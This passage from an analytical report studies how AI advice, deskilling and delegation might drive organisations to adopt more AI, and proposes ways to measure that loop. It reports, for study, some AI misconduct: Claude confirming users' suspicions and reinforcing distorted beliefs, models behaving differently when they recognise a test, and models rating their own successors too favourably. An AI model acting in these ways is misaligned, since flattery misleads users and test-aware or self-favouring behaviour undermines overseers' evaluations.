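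Some conversations contained a reinforcing loop in which users asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude agreed, and they built further beliefs on its answer. Most conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorted beliefs escalated in this way. When users handed over decisions, they most often came back for help with the next decision without handing over increasingly important ones. This is some evidence against rapid growth in delegation, although a substantial number of these conversations did escalate. The researchers could not follow people from one conversation to the next, so they would not have seen slower growth.

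Sharma and colleagues measured change over time using the rated conversations, which dated from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risks rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. A shift towards personal topics does not fully explain the rise, because the share also grew within the riskiest topics. New models, changes in who rated conversations, or changes in how much people were willing to disclose may have contributed. Users generally gave risky conversations more approval than average.

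These rates are a poor measure of deference at work. If the head of claims accepted a recommendation to buy software without checking the advice, that would probably not count as a serious risk in the study, because its categories concern false beliefs and personal values. A company could hand over much of its judgement to AI through conversations that would all look harmless on this scale.

### When AI writes more than people can review

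Programming provides better evidence about organisations because software companies record who wrote each change to their code and who checked it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of accepted code changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

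AI probably caused much of this increase, but perhaps not all of it. In the researchers' main estimate, a developer's own use of AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the rise affected all developers at once in early 2026, so better AI models or something else could have caused it. The order itself made little immediate difference. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, and developers who used it more gained more.

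The total number of proposed changes rose even faster, to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company's review process changed a great deal:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | 99 |
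| Reviewed by software | 19 | 260 |

*Approximate figures, calculated from the percentages that He and colleagues report and scaled to 100 changes in early 2025. Software and people reviewed some of the same changes.*

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. Much of the extra human review was approval without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

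Review became a bottleneck. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. Across all changes, the equivalent figure peaked at 66 hours and then fell because fewer changes went through careful human review. Late in the period, the company also began letting software approve some changes.

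It is less certain that the bottleneck led the company to use more AI. Software review overtook human review shortly after the June 2025 order, before the steepest rise in AI-written code, so the company may have introduced it as part of the same push for AI rather than in response to a backlog. Automatic approval fits the bottleneck explanation better because it came later, when reviewers were already overloaded. If the company adopted it because of that overload, AI output created a need for more AI without anyone asking a language model for advice.

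Public projects show similar pressure on reviewers. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined code from 224 organisations with AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 per cent. Human comments per line fell to 36 per cent of their earlier level for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes, some of which probably also involved AI.

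Comments per line could have fallen without reviewers becoming lazy. With the same number of comments and 183 per cent more code, the rate would have dropped to about 35 per cent of its earlier level. At He and colleagues' company, the number of commented reviews also held steady at three a month. Together, these figures suggest that people's capacity for careful review stayed roughly the same while the amount of code grew.

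Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who wrote that staff have "no choice but to ask another astra" (OpenAI's model Astra) to read what the first one produced. One person's post cannot show how common this is, but it describes people using more AI because they can't keep up with AI output.

Automating review at He and colleagues' company could still have been a good decision. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can miss slow damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands.

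### What the records leave out

Usage records seldom show what people would have done without AI, and the problem gets worse as AI spreads. He and colleagues could compare AI users with 113 developers who had no recorded use of the company's two main AI tools, but about a third of those developers had submitted at least one change labelled as written by AI. By the last model release in the study, only 36 developers were still working without the tools. The estimated average effect of starting to use AI ranges from about 14 to 42 per cent, largely because the statistical methods treat the company-wide rise in early 2026 differently. A company can avoid this problem by withholding AI advice from some people at random, but only while enough of them can still work without it.

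In policing, it is uncertain even whether officers follow the software's predictions. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) drew on PredPol's predictions but could not establish whether officers patrolled the places it recommended. Without that information, nobody can tell how much the software influenced later crime data.

The records also rarely include the reasons an organisation extended its use of AI. The software company's logs show when automated review overtook human review, but not who proposed the change, whether reviewers had complained or whether anyone had asked an AI system for advice. That information would be in budgets, meeting minutes and the decision-makers' memories.

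## Surveys and documented cases in firms and governments

Surveys can capture some of the reasons for using AI that usage records leave out. The most relevant one is from Confluent, a company whose software supplies live business data to other systems, including AI. Confluent polled 200 senior British executives, and Decision Marketing's *British bosses now ask AI whether they should use AI* reports that 47 per cent said they use AI to guide decisions about whether to use it, while 33 per cent said they use it to help decide when to introduce it.

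The poll is evidence that executives ask for the kind of advice the feedback loop requires. It does not show what the AI recommended or whether the executives would have decided differently without it. If 47 out of 100 executives consulted AI about an adoption decision, and slanted advice changed one in ten of those decisions, fewer than five of the 100 decisions would change.

### How much the Confluent poll can show

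According to *UK leaders back data streaming engineers for faster AI* (Salivio, 2026), the market research firm 3Gem questioned the executives, who all worked in private companies, in the second half of 2025. If the sample was random, the 47 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. But commercial polls often rely on volunteers, and executives who like AI may be more willing to answer questions about it.

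A bigger problem is that Confluent's announcement, which appeared as Finance Derivative's *UK bosses can't make decisions without AI*, lists the decisions that executives use AI to guide but omits the questions 3Gem asked. An executive who asked a chatbot whether to automate a department would count, but so might one who used it to add up the costs of a plan she had already approved. It is also unclear whether the 47 per cent refers to all 200 executives or only to the 62 per cent who use AI for most of their decisions, which would make it about 29 per cent of the whole sample.

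Accounts of the same poll also differ. Decision Marketing reports that 46 per cent of executives now rely more on AI than on their colleagues' advice. In Sim's *Have AI Tools Become Executives New Sounding Boards?*, they say they *would* rely on AI over colleagues, which could describe a hypothetical choice. The announcement describes bosses handing key decisions to AI, but Confluent's *Quick Thinking 2.0* adds that 59 per cent of the executives still frequently rely on gut instinct. At least 21 per cent must therefore rely on instinct frequently and also use AI for most decisions, so that use cannot always mean leaving the decisions to AI.

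The poll also found that 70 per cent of executives second-guess their own judgement when AI disagrees with them. Second-guessing is a weaker response than following the AI's advice, and it may be sensible. If the head of claims at the home insurer rechecks her figures after a chatbot flags them, she may find a mistake. A matching question about disagreement with a colleague would have shown whether executives treat AI differently.

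Two other answers are relevant to link 3, because they concern how companies make decisions. 65 per cent of the executives said decision-making had become less collaborative since the adoption of AI, and Sim reports that 83 per cent feel less stressed when AI backs them up. With less discussion, colleagues have fewer chances to spot a weak argument, and executives who feel reassured have a reason to ask the AI again. But these are the executives' own impressions, and 3Gem did not observe how they made decisions before they had AI.

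Confluent has a commercial interest in some of the findings. For example, 91 per cent of the executives said they would have more confidence in AI that used real-time data, and 67 per cent planned to invest more in the kind of technology Confluent sells. Richard Jones, a Confluent vice president, warned of "blind trust" in AI and recommended giving it better data. Better data could improve advice about stock or prices, but up-to-date sales figures would not correct a model that overestimates what AI can do.

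### Adoption surveys

Official surveys usually measure whether firms use AI, not whether they consulted it before deciding to do so. Decision Marketing cites figures from the UK's technology department showing that about one in six businesses uses AI and that most have no active plans to use it. The law firm CMS's *Rising AI Optimism, Untapped Potential* (2026) summarises data from the Office for National Statistics and a survey of chief financial officers by the accountancy firm Deloitte.

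| Group in the UK | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confluent's executives | Use AI to guide decisions on whether to use AI | 47% |
| Businesses (technology department) | Use AI | about 17% |
| Businesses with ten or more employees (ONS) | Use AI | 35% |
| Employees | Use AI for work or education | 55% |
| Chief financial officers (Deloitte) | Expect AI to improve performance materially | 73% |

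*Figures from Decision Marketing and CMS.*

The two figures for businesses probably differ partly because the ONS figure leaves out the smallest firms. Use by employees is higher than adoption by firms, which suggests that many people use AI without their company officially adopting it. However, the employee figure also includes education. An executive could therefore ask ChatGPT about automation while her company has no AI of its own, as in the insurer's case.

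The ONS data provide mixed evidence on link 4. The share of firms using AI rose from 12 per cent in late 2023 to 35 per cent in mid-2026, but the average number of AI technologies per adopting firm rose only from 1.4 to 1.6. If adopting one AI technology strongly encouraged a firm to adopt another, the average might have risen faster.

However, new adopters can hide such an increase. Suppose that, out of 100 firms, 12 adopted AI early and 23 adopted it later, and that the later adopters use an average of 1.2 technologies. If the overall average is 1.6, the early adopters must now average about 2.4, up from 1.4. Data that followed the same firms over time would show whether this happened. They would also show how many firms had stopped using AI. A rise of 23 percentage points could mean that 23 of every 100 firms started and none stopped, or that 28 started and five stopped.

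Deloitte's survey is more informative about preferences. The share of chief financial officers who expected AI to materially improve performance rose from 39 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 73 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. While 93 per cent expected to spend more on digital technology over the next year, only half expected productivity gains in that time. Spending before the benefits arrive is normal with new technology, and 78 per cent expected gains within five years. But it means many companies are setting budgets based on expectations, which are easier for advice to influence than a record of results.

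The finance chiefs also named AI, along with cost control and outsourcing, as a leading reason for recruiting fewer graduates. This is direct, if self-reported, evidence for part of link 3, because a company that trains fewer juniors will later have fewer people who can do the work without AI. The ONS data show no significant effect on total headcount so far, which is consistent with companies cutting graduate recruitment while keeping their experienced staff. None of these figures shows whether AI advice contributed to the adoption of AI or to the cuts in recruitment.

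### A minister's question to ChatGPT

Governments sometimes have to disclose their conversations with AI. In January 2025, someone requested the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the UK minister responsible for AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused because separating his official conversations from his private ones would cost more than the legal limit of £600 (*Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025). It suggested a narrower request and released the official conversations the following month (*Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025).

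One of Kyle's questions was "Why is AI adoption so slow in the UK small and medium business community?" ChatGPT listed ten reasons, including cost, a shortage of skills, uncertain returns, data protection law and a lack of government support. Then, without being asked, it suggested ways to encourage adoption, such as publicity campaigns, ready-made products, government grants, training and partnerships with technology companies.

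Some of the ten reasons could justify a firm's decision not to adopt AI. ChatGPT wrote that the costs might look too high for businesses with narrow margins, and that standard products might not fit their needs. But it presented every reason as a barrier to overcome and did not suggest that some firms might have no use for AI. Decision Marketing reports that, in the department's own figures, the lack of an identified need is one of the two barriers businesses cite most often. The closest items on ChatGPT's list were poor awareness of AI's benefits and a lack of success stories, both of which imply that the benefits exist.

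This slant may have come from the question, which presupposed that adoption was too slow. A model with a pro-AI bias could have given the same answer, and so could one that went along with the user. Asking the same model why small firms were adopting AI so quickly could help distinguish these explanations. If it listed pressures on firms and ways to slow adoption, the original answer was probably shaped more by the question than by a bias towards AI.

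Some press coverage went further than the record. Villegas (2025), in *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals*, wrote that Kyle had asked how to accelerate adoption, but ChatGPT added that part of the answer unprompted. In The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*, a government spokesperson said that Kyle's use of ChatGPT "does not substitute comprehensive advice he routinely receives from officials", and described AI as a labour-saving tool. The other released questions fit this account, since Kyle asked which podcasts to appear on and asked for explanations of antimatter, quantum physics and digital inclusion.

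The record does not connect the answer with any policy. The released conversations are undated, so they do not show whether the question came before or after a particular decision. The government also had other reasons to promote AI. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, had already spoken of putting AI "into the veins" of the British state. On the day Villegas's article appeared, Starmer announced plans to use AI to reform the civil service, and Kyle said the plans would "almost certainly" reduce its headcount.

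The AI's answer favoured more adoption, which is consistent with link 1, but the case provides no evidence that Kyle followed the advice or that it changed what the government wanted. The influence may have run the other way, if the government already wanted more AI and gave the job to a minister who then asked why it was spreading slowly. Kyle's role would then resemble that of the automation manager in the insurer's story, who asks the language model about payouts. But the insurer created the manager's post because of earlier AI advice, and the government is not known to have done the same.

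The record also covers only part of one minister's use of ChatGPT. The disclosure law does not apply to private conversations, even if they influence how a minister thinks about public business. In response to another request, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said its other ministers had not used ChatGPT in an official capacity.

### South Africa's withdrawn AI policy

AI was used in writing South Africa's draft national AI policy. The communications department published the draft on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it 16 days later because at least 6 of its 67 references were fictitious. According to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), the draft proposed an AI Commission, an Ethics Board and a regulator, along with tax breaks, grants and subsidies to encourage companies to collaborate. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal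 of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) notes that the draft also aimed to increase the use of AI across the economy.

Outsiders discovered the problem. Most of the dates come from Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* and SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), and the last comes from ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

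| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Cabinet approves the draft |
| 10 April | The government publishes it for comment |
| 24 April | An organisation called Article One writes to the minister about problems in the draft |
| 25 April | The news outlet News24 reports that some references are fictitious |
| 26 April | The minister, Solly Malatsi, announces the withdrawal |
| 26 May | Malatsi and senior officials answer questions in Parliament |
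| 12 June | The government formally withdraws the draft |

The false references were to nonexistent articles in real journals. The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy* reports that the editors of three of the journals confirmed this to News24.

How the references got into the draft is less clear. Malatsi called AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation". At the hearing in May, the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, said that two suspended officials had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft, which nobody had disclosed at the time. But she also traced the references to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish. When a committee member asked whether the false references had come from that document, she would not confirm it. ChatGPT's role in inventing the references therefore remains an inference.

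There is even less support for the idea that ChatGPT made the policy more favourable to AI. The law firm Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* says the department built the draft on a policy framework from August 2024, and that the next version will probably keep much the same general direction. DLA Piper thought the draft would disappoint AI developers because it focused mainly on governing AI and said too little about supporting the industry. This criticism is some evidence against a strong pro-AI slant, whatever ChatGPT contributed.

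The case documents part of link 4, in which AI becomes involved in more decisions, including decisions about AI. If ChatGPT did produce the references, the case also shows people accepting AI output without checking it, which is close to link 2. It provides no evidence that biased advice or earlier use of AI led the department to use ChatGPT.

#### Why outside checking worked

The draft passed through several stages of internal review and Cabinet approved it before anyone outside government looked up the references. According to ITWeb, Malatsi told MPs that his office had not checked each reference. The department also had no system for detecting undisclosed AI use by staff.

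Publication made the correction possible. The government had to show the draft to people who had no part in writing it, and anyone could search for the articles it cited. A company's internal report on whether to automate would not normally get such scrutiny. The error was also easy to prove, because a reader can check whether an article exists. It is much harder to prove that a report undervalues keeping experienced clerks.

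This balancing loop reversed a document, but the department did not conclude that it should use less AI. According to Moonstone, it plans to require staff to disclose and check AI-generated material, and it is working with the National School of Government on wider guidance. Malatsi said there was nothing inherently wrong with using AI, but The Next Web reports that the chair of the parliamentary committee suggested the department "skip using ChatGPT this time".

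The new rules could reduce or increase AI use. Having to verify everything would make AI less convenient, while clear permission might encourage officials who had avoided it. Counting the official documents that involve AI before and after the rules take effect would help show which effect is larger.

Malatsi also appointed seven unpaid outside experts to review the department's next draft, though officials will still write it. When MPs asked whether the government had the capacity to lead policy on such a fast-moving subject, he replied, "The truth of the matter is we don't", and said he hoped officials would learn from the experts. An institution that has lost skill by delegating might be in the same position, but there is no sign that AI caused the lack of expertise here, and the department may never have had it.

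Correcting the mistake has taken much longer than finding it. In May, the department planned to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027. By late October, the draft was due to go to Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026).

In a similar case, South Africa's home affairs department suspended two officials after AI-invented references turned up in another Cabinet-approved policy document, TechCentral reports. According to Legalbrief, some references combined real titles with the wrong authors and dates, and the department appointed two law firms to handle the disciplinary process and a review. The two cases suggest that the weakness lay in how the government checked documents and was not limited to one team.

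### Models that assess models

AI laboratories can involve AI in decisions about AI by using models to assess other models, even if they never ask a chatbot for policy advice. In the study of Claude conversations described earlier, for example, Claude models rated the risks, and the researchers checked how often those ratings came within one level of a person's.

Agreement within one level is a lenient standard on a scale of "none", "mild", "moderate" and "severe". A rater who always answered "mild" would fail only when a person had answered "severe". The test is therefore some evidence that the overall pattern is right, but much weaker evidence that the models can recognise the rare conversations that matter most.

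The preference model that the same study tested also helps determine how the next model behaves. Both uses are documented examples of AI influencing the development or assessment of AI. Neither shows that a laboratory released a model because another model had approved it, or that using AI for assessment led the laboratory to use it for more decisions. A post by an OpenAI researcher, quoted in the previous section, describes something like the second effect.

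A laboratory could investigate this by having people and models assess the same new system separately, then recording which assessment determined the decision to release it. Ideally, the assessors would include a competitor's model, because models can favour products that share their name, so a laboratory's own model might rate its successor too highly.

### When organisations limit or drop AI

Documented retreats from AI are uncommon, and some apparent examples are rules that existed from the start. *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reports that Irish civil servants may use certain AI tools but "remain forbidden" from using them to generate answers to TDs (members of the lower house of Ireland's parliament). The rule limits link 4 for this one task and, as a side effect, keeps officials in practice at writing the answers. Nothing indicates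 that the departments adopted it after something went wrong.

It is also hard to know how well the rule works. The departments deny using AI for these answers, but the South African minister did not know that his officials had used ChatGPT until journalists questioned the references. A denial is more convincing if the department can check whether its officials used AI.

The police departments that dropped predictive policing software, described in the previous section, are a closer match for a reversal based on experience.

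| Organisation | Had used AI for the task | Reported a bad result | Then used less AI for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police in Milpitas, California | Yes | Yes, "minimal benefit" | Yes |
| South Africa's communications department | Yes | Yes, false references | Not known |
| Irish government departments | No, by their own account | No | No change reported |

The table probably underrepresents reversals in private companies. Governments publish contracts and answer questions in parliament, whereas a company can stop paying for software without telling anyone. Suppliers also have more reason to publicise a new customer than a lost one. Surveys could correct for this by asking firms which AI tools they stopped using in the past year, why, and who or what took over the work.

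The last of these questions matters because an organisation that drops one AI system may replace it with another instead of returning the work to people. If the insurer cancelled its claims software and bought a competitor's, the first supplier would record a lost customer, but the insurer would depend on AI as much as before. To return the work to people, the insurer would have to hire clerks, and its managers might ask a language model whether that was worth the cost, even though such models can be biased towards whatever is already in place.

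## How such a loop might be detected early

The home insurer is most likely to detect a loop if it starts measuring before it buys the software, while it still has six clerks to compare the software with. It would need to measure each link separately, because biased advice, lost skill and better software can all increase AI use in the same way. No organisation is known to have measured all four links.

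### Link 1: testing the adviser

The insurer could test its language model for both pro-AI bias and status quo bias by using matched cases like those described earlier, in which software and clerks cost the same and perform equally well. With 40 cases, four versions of each (software or clerks, new or already in place) and ten repeats of each version, the test takes 1,600 questions, which a script can submit at low cost. The repeats reduce random variation in the answers, but the result still depends on only 40 cases.

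The insurer should repeat the test every quarter and after each update, using the same product its managers use. A test through a different channel could miss a bias that managers encounter, as GPT-4o's preference for its own brand showed. Some questions should come from a manager who prefers software and others from one who prefers clerks, because some models favor the option the user prefers.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes 14 ways to track AI's role in AI research. Replaying managers' real questions with the options swapped would make the test harder to recognise. The insurer should also keep its cases private and change them regularly, in case a supplier tunes its model to do well on them.

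### Link 2: recording a judgement before the advice

Managers could record their choice before they see the AI's advice and again afterwards. Suppose that in 100 decisions, they favour AI in 45 at first and in 57 at the end. They switched to AI in 15 cases and away from it in three, a net shift of 12. Some people change their minds on a second look anyway, so the test also needs a group that reconsiders without advice. If that group shifts toward AI by five decisions per 100, the advice accounts for about seven of the 12.

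This takes a few minutes per decision and changes how people decide. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends the step partly because it keeps people from anchoring on the AI's answer. The measured shift will therefore probably understate AI's influence on managers who skip the step.

The measure gets harder to interpret over the years. In the experiment on judging faces, people's answers moved towards the AI's bias even before they saw its advice. If the insurer's managers changed in the same way, they might favour AI in 70 decisions before seeing the advice and in 72 afterwards. The shift would have shrunk from 12 to two, although the adviser's influence had grown. The insurer should therefore also track the managers' judgements before they see the advice, and compare them with those of managers who have rarely used the adviser.

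### Link 3: unaided drills and the price of going back

Twice a year, the insurer could have its clerks process a sample of claims without the software and compare their speed and accuracy with results from before it adopted the software. Park and colleagues call such exercises "fire drills". Their model predicts that people regain a skill more slowly than they lose it, so an occasional drill should last long enough to show how quickly the clerks improve.

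Drills slow down the service, and managers can make the results look better by announcing the date or choosing the best clerks. Drills are also a poor test of capacity, because two clerks who handle 50 claims perfectly might not be able to handle 2,000 a week.

The insurer could track its capacity to return to the old method by estimating each year how much money and time the return would take, including hiring, training, new forms and leaving the contract. A year after adoption, the estimate might be £80,000 and two months. Two years later, with no clerks left, it might be £400,000 and eleven months. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal right to switch a system off while lacking a workable alternative. The estimate would reveal that problem if someone other than the automation manager prepared it.

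*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) proposes a register of every AI component that an important service relies on. A component is "degradable" if the service could fall back on a manual or simpler method within acceptable limits, and "irreducible" if the service would fail without it. A component's move from degradable to irreducible is a clear sign of growing dependence. Such registers are often incomplete because purchased products can contain AI that nobody has recorded.

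The cost of going back measures the insurer's ability to reverse course, but link 3 also concerns its preferences. To measure those, the insurer could give its managers the same matched cases it gives the language model. If the managers still choose clerks in half of them, the insurer may be buying software because it has no alternative rather than because its managers have come to prefer it.

Outsiders would have to rely on public records. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about ways to detect AI systems operating outside human control. Their paper, *Signals in the Noise*, rates procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as easy to monitor for institutional drift but of only medium value as evidence. The team has not validated its methods on real incidents.

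### Link 4: AI's part in decisions about AI

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes. For this loop, the share of decisions about AI in which AI took part is more relevant. Chan and colleagues propose a short survey that companies could attach to their approval process. Companies would use it to record whether AI suggested the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo, made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged, or raised a risk that changed the decision. Without these distinctions, a manager who used AI to tidy a memo would count the same as one who let it choose the supplier.

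Chan and colleagues rate the survey's feasibility as low to moderate, because a company must first define which decisions count, and staff may understate how much they used AI. They also suggest a list of actions AI may take without human approval. A dated version of this list would be less subjective than the survey. At the software company described earlier, it would have shown when software began approving code changes on its own.

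Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, predict that organisations that make AI easier to deploy without limiting its authority will see more decisions start with AI and fewer substantive human interventions. Their theory has not yet been calibrated on data. A fall in interventions would fit it, but would also fit an AI that makes fewer mistakes. Planted errors can help separate the two:

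| | People catch most planted errors | People miss most planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Few overrides** | The advice is probably good | People are probably not checking |
| **Many overrides** | The advice is probably poor | People are probably rejecting advice for the wrong reasons |

In a decision about AI, a planted error could be a saving counted twice in the business case. Someone would have to correct it before the decision took effect.

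*EduPanel* (2026) reports a trial in which experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 per cent of the largest errors but only 29 per cent of the smallest. They revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17 per cent) as when it was wrong (21 per cent), so counting revisions alone would have revealed little about how well they were checking.

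If 50 of 1,000 AI recommendations were wrong and the insurer's staff performed like these experts, they would reject about 22 of the wrong recommendations and 95 of the 950 good ones. About four out of five overrides would be mistakes, yet the override rate of nearly 12 per cent might look like healthy scrutiny. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends recording the reasons for rejections and the time spent on reviews, and examining individual cases.

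Planted errors have drawbacks too. If only 20 are planted, a catch rate of 44 per cent has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Staff may also learn to spot the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge employees' performance.

### Withholding advice at random

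The strongest test of whether advice increases adoption is to withhold the advice from a random subset of adoption decisions. Prices and software quality then affect both groups equally on average, so a lasting difference in approval rates comes from the advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a precedent in which a judge received an algorithm's recommendations about pretrial release only in randomly selected cases.

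The main difficulty is the number of decisions. If the approval rate is p₁ with advice and p₂ without it, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). For approval rates of 60 and 50 per cent, n is 385.

| Approval with advice | Approval without advice | Decisions per group | Time needed at 20 decisions a year |
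|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 36 | 4 years |
| 70% | 50% | 91 | 9 years |
| 60% | 50% | 385 | 39 years |
| 55% | 50% | 1,562 | 156 years |

The last two rows may be the most realistic. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on courts and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A single insurer could not detect a modest effect in time to act on it, but 39 insurers making 20 decisions a year each could together detect a 10-point difference within a year.

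#### When people adapt to the advice

Randomising which decisions get AI advice can give a wrong estimate of the advice's effect if people adapt. A manager who gets advice on half of her decisions may apply what she learned to the other half, which makes the two groups more alike. She may also become less used to the advice than someone who always gets it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance had dealt with this problem.

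They propose randomising people instead. Some always get advice, some never do, some start at staggered times and some stop at staggered times. They designed this mainly to study the quality of decisions, but it would also work for approval rates. At one point in the trial, the insurers' managers might approve AI projects at these rates:

| Managers' access to advice | Approval of AI projects |
|---|---|
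| Never had it | 50% |
| Have just received it for the first time | 56% |
| Have always had it | 65% |
| Have just lost it after always having it | 58% |

*Invented figures.*

The advice has an immediate effect of 6 points, and getting used to it adds another 9. The second figure would test the assumption in Oberman's model that an adviser's influence grows with use. The managers who have lost the advice still approve projects at a rate 8 points higher than those who never had it, which would be evidence that their own preferences had changed.

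This design needs more data. Managers at the same insurer also talk to each other, so it would be safer to randomise whole companies. If decisions within a company have a correlation of 0.05, the number of insurers required nearly doubles, from 39 to 76. Managers without official advice may also consult their own chatbots. If a third of them did, and responded in the same way, the expected difference would fall from 10 points to under 7, and each group would need about 864 decisions before allowing for the correlation.

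Wang and Baiocchi's design also assumes that the algorithm stays the same, but companies often update language models. Approval rates do not show whether the advice was good. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) offers a way to compare the accuracy of people's decisions with and without AI, but an insurer rarely learns how well the software it rejected would have performed.

### Early-warning signals from ecology

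Ecologists have looked for signs that a lake or other ecosystem is about to change abruptly. Near some kinds of tipping points, a system recovers more slowly from disturbances, so successive measurements become more alike and fluctuations get larger. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) cites a 2009 paper by Scheffer and colleagues among the main works on this method.

The same idea applies to a simple loop with a gain of g, in which this year's change in AI's share of decisions equals g times last year's change, plus a random shock. The correlation between successive changes is then g, and their variance is 1/(1 − g²) times the variance of the shocks. That factor is 1.33 when g is 0.5 and 5.3 when g is 0.9. An insurer whose loop gain rose from 0.5 to 0.9 would see the variance of its yearly changes grow about fourfold before adoption began to run away. The method is attractive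 because it requires only adoption records, not knowledge of which link is getting stronger.

The records would be far too short. With 20 yearly changes, an estimated gain of 0.5 has a margin of error of nearly 0.4. Reducing that margin to 0.1 would take about 288 years of data. Monthly figures would not help much if most of the insurer's decisions about AI follow the annual budget.

Better tools can also produce this signal without a loop. Suppose improving software raises AI's share by 0.25 points in the first year, 0.5 in the second, 0.75 in the third and so on for 20 years. The standard formula gives a correlation of 0.85 between successive changes, even though the gain is zero. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) describes a method that removes local trends to reduce such false alarms, but in adoption data it could also remove growth that a loop caused.

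Even a fairly good signal would produce many false alarms if runaway loops were rare. If 10 of 100 companies were approaching the threshold, and the signal appeared in seven of them and in 18 of the other 90, only seven of the 25 alarms would be correct. *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* (2026) cites earlier work on a related mistake, the prosecutor's fallacy. Researchers make this mistake when they look for signals only in systems known to have collapsed, and so overestimate how well the signals predict collapse.

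The signals can also come too late. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* finds that in a system with fast and slow parts, stable fast changes can hide the slow loss of stability until just before the tipping point. At the insurer, daily use of the software might settle quickly while the clerks' skills declined over years. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that such signals in hive temperature gave no useful warning before honey bee colonies collapsed.

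For a single organisation, these statistics are therefore much less useful than drills or matched cases. They might help a regulator with long records from hundreds of companies, but only if those companies had similar loops and the regulator could account for new AI models that affected all of them at once.

### Separating a loop from better tools

Randomly withholding advice accounts for the possibility that adoption rose because the tools improved, but it tests only the loop that runs through advice. Clerks' loss of skill could still drive adoption in both groups. To check for that, the insurer needs its own record of how good the tools are. Each year, it could give a fresh sample of claims to its software and to experienced clerks who have never used it, perhaps from another company.

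| Year | Software errors | Clerks' errors | Software cost per claim | Claims decided by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 6% | £4 | 20% |
| 2 | 5% | 6% | £3 | 45% |
| 3 | 5% | 6% | £3 | 70% |

*Invented figures.*

Better and cheaper software could explain the rise in year 2. The rise in year 3 needs another explanation, because neither quality nor price had changed. It may be harmless, for example if the insurer was finishing a rollout planned the year before. A dated plan and the written reasons for each extension would help settle this. If the insurer extended its use of the software because no clerks were left to handle the claims, link 3 would be operating.

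The insurer could also keep a few randomly chosen branches on the same version of the software for two years. If those branches extended its use as quickly as the others, improvements to the software were probably not the main reason for the expansion. However, customers of those branches would get an older product. The test is also imperfect, since managers who hear about better versions elsewhere may become more enthusiastic about AI in general.

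### Who should measure

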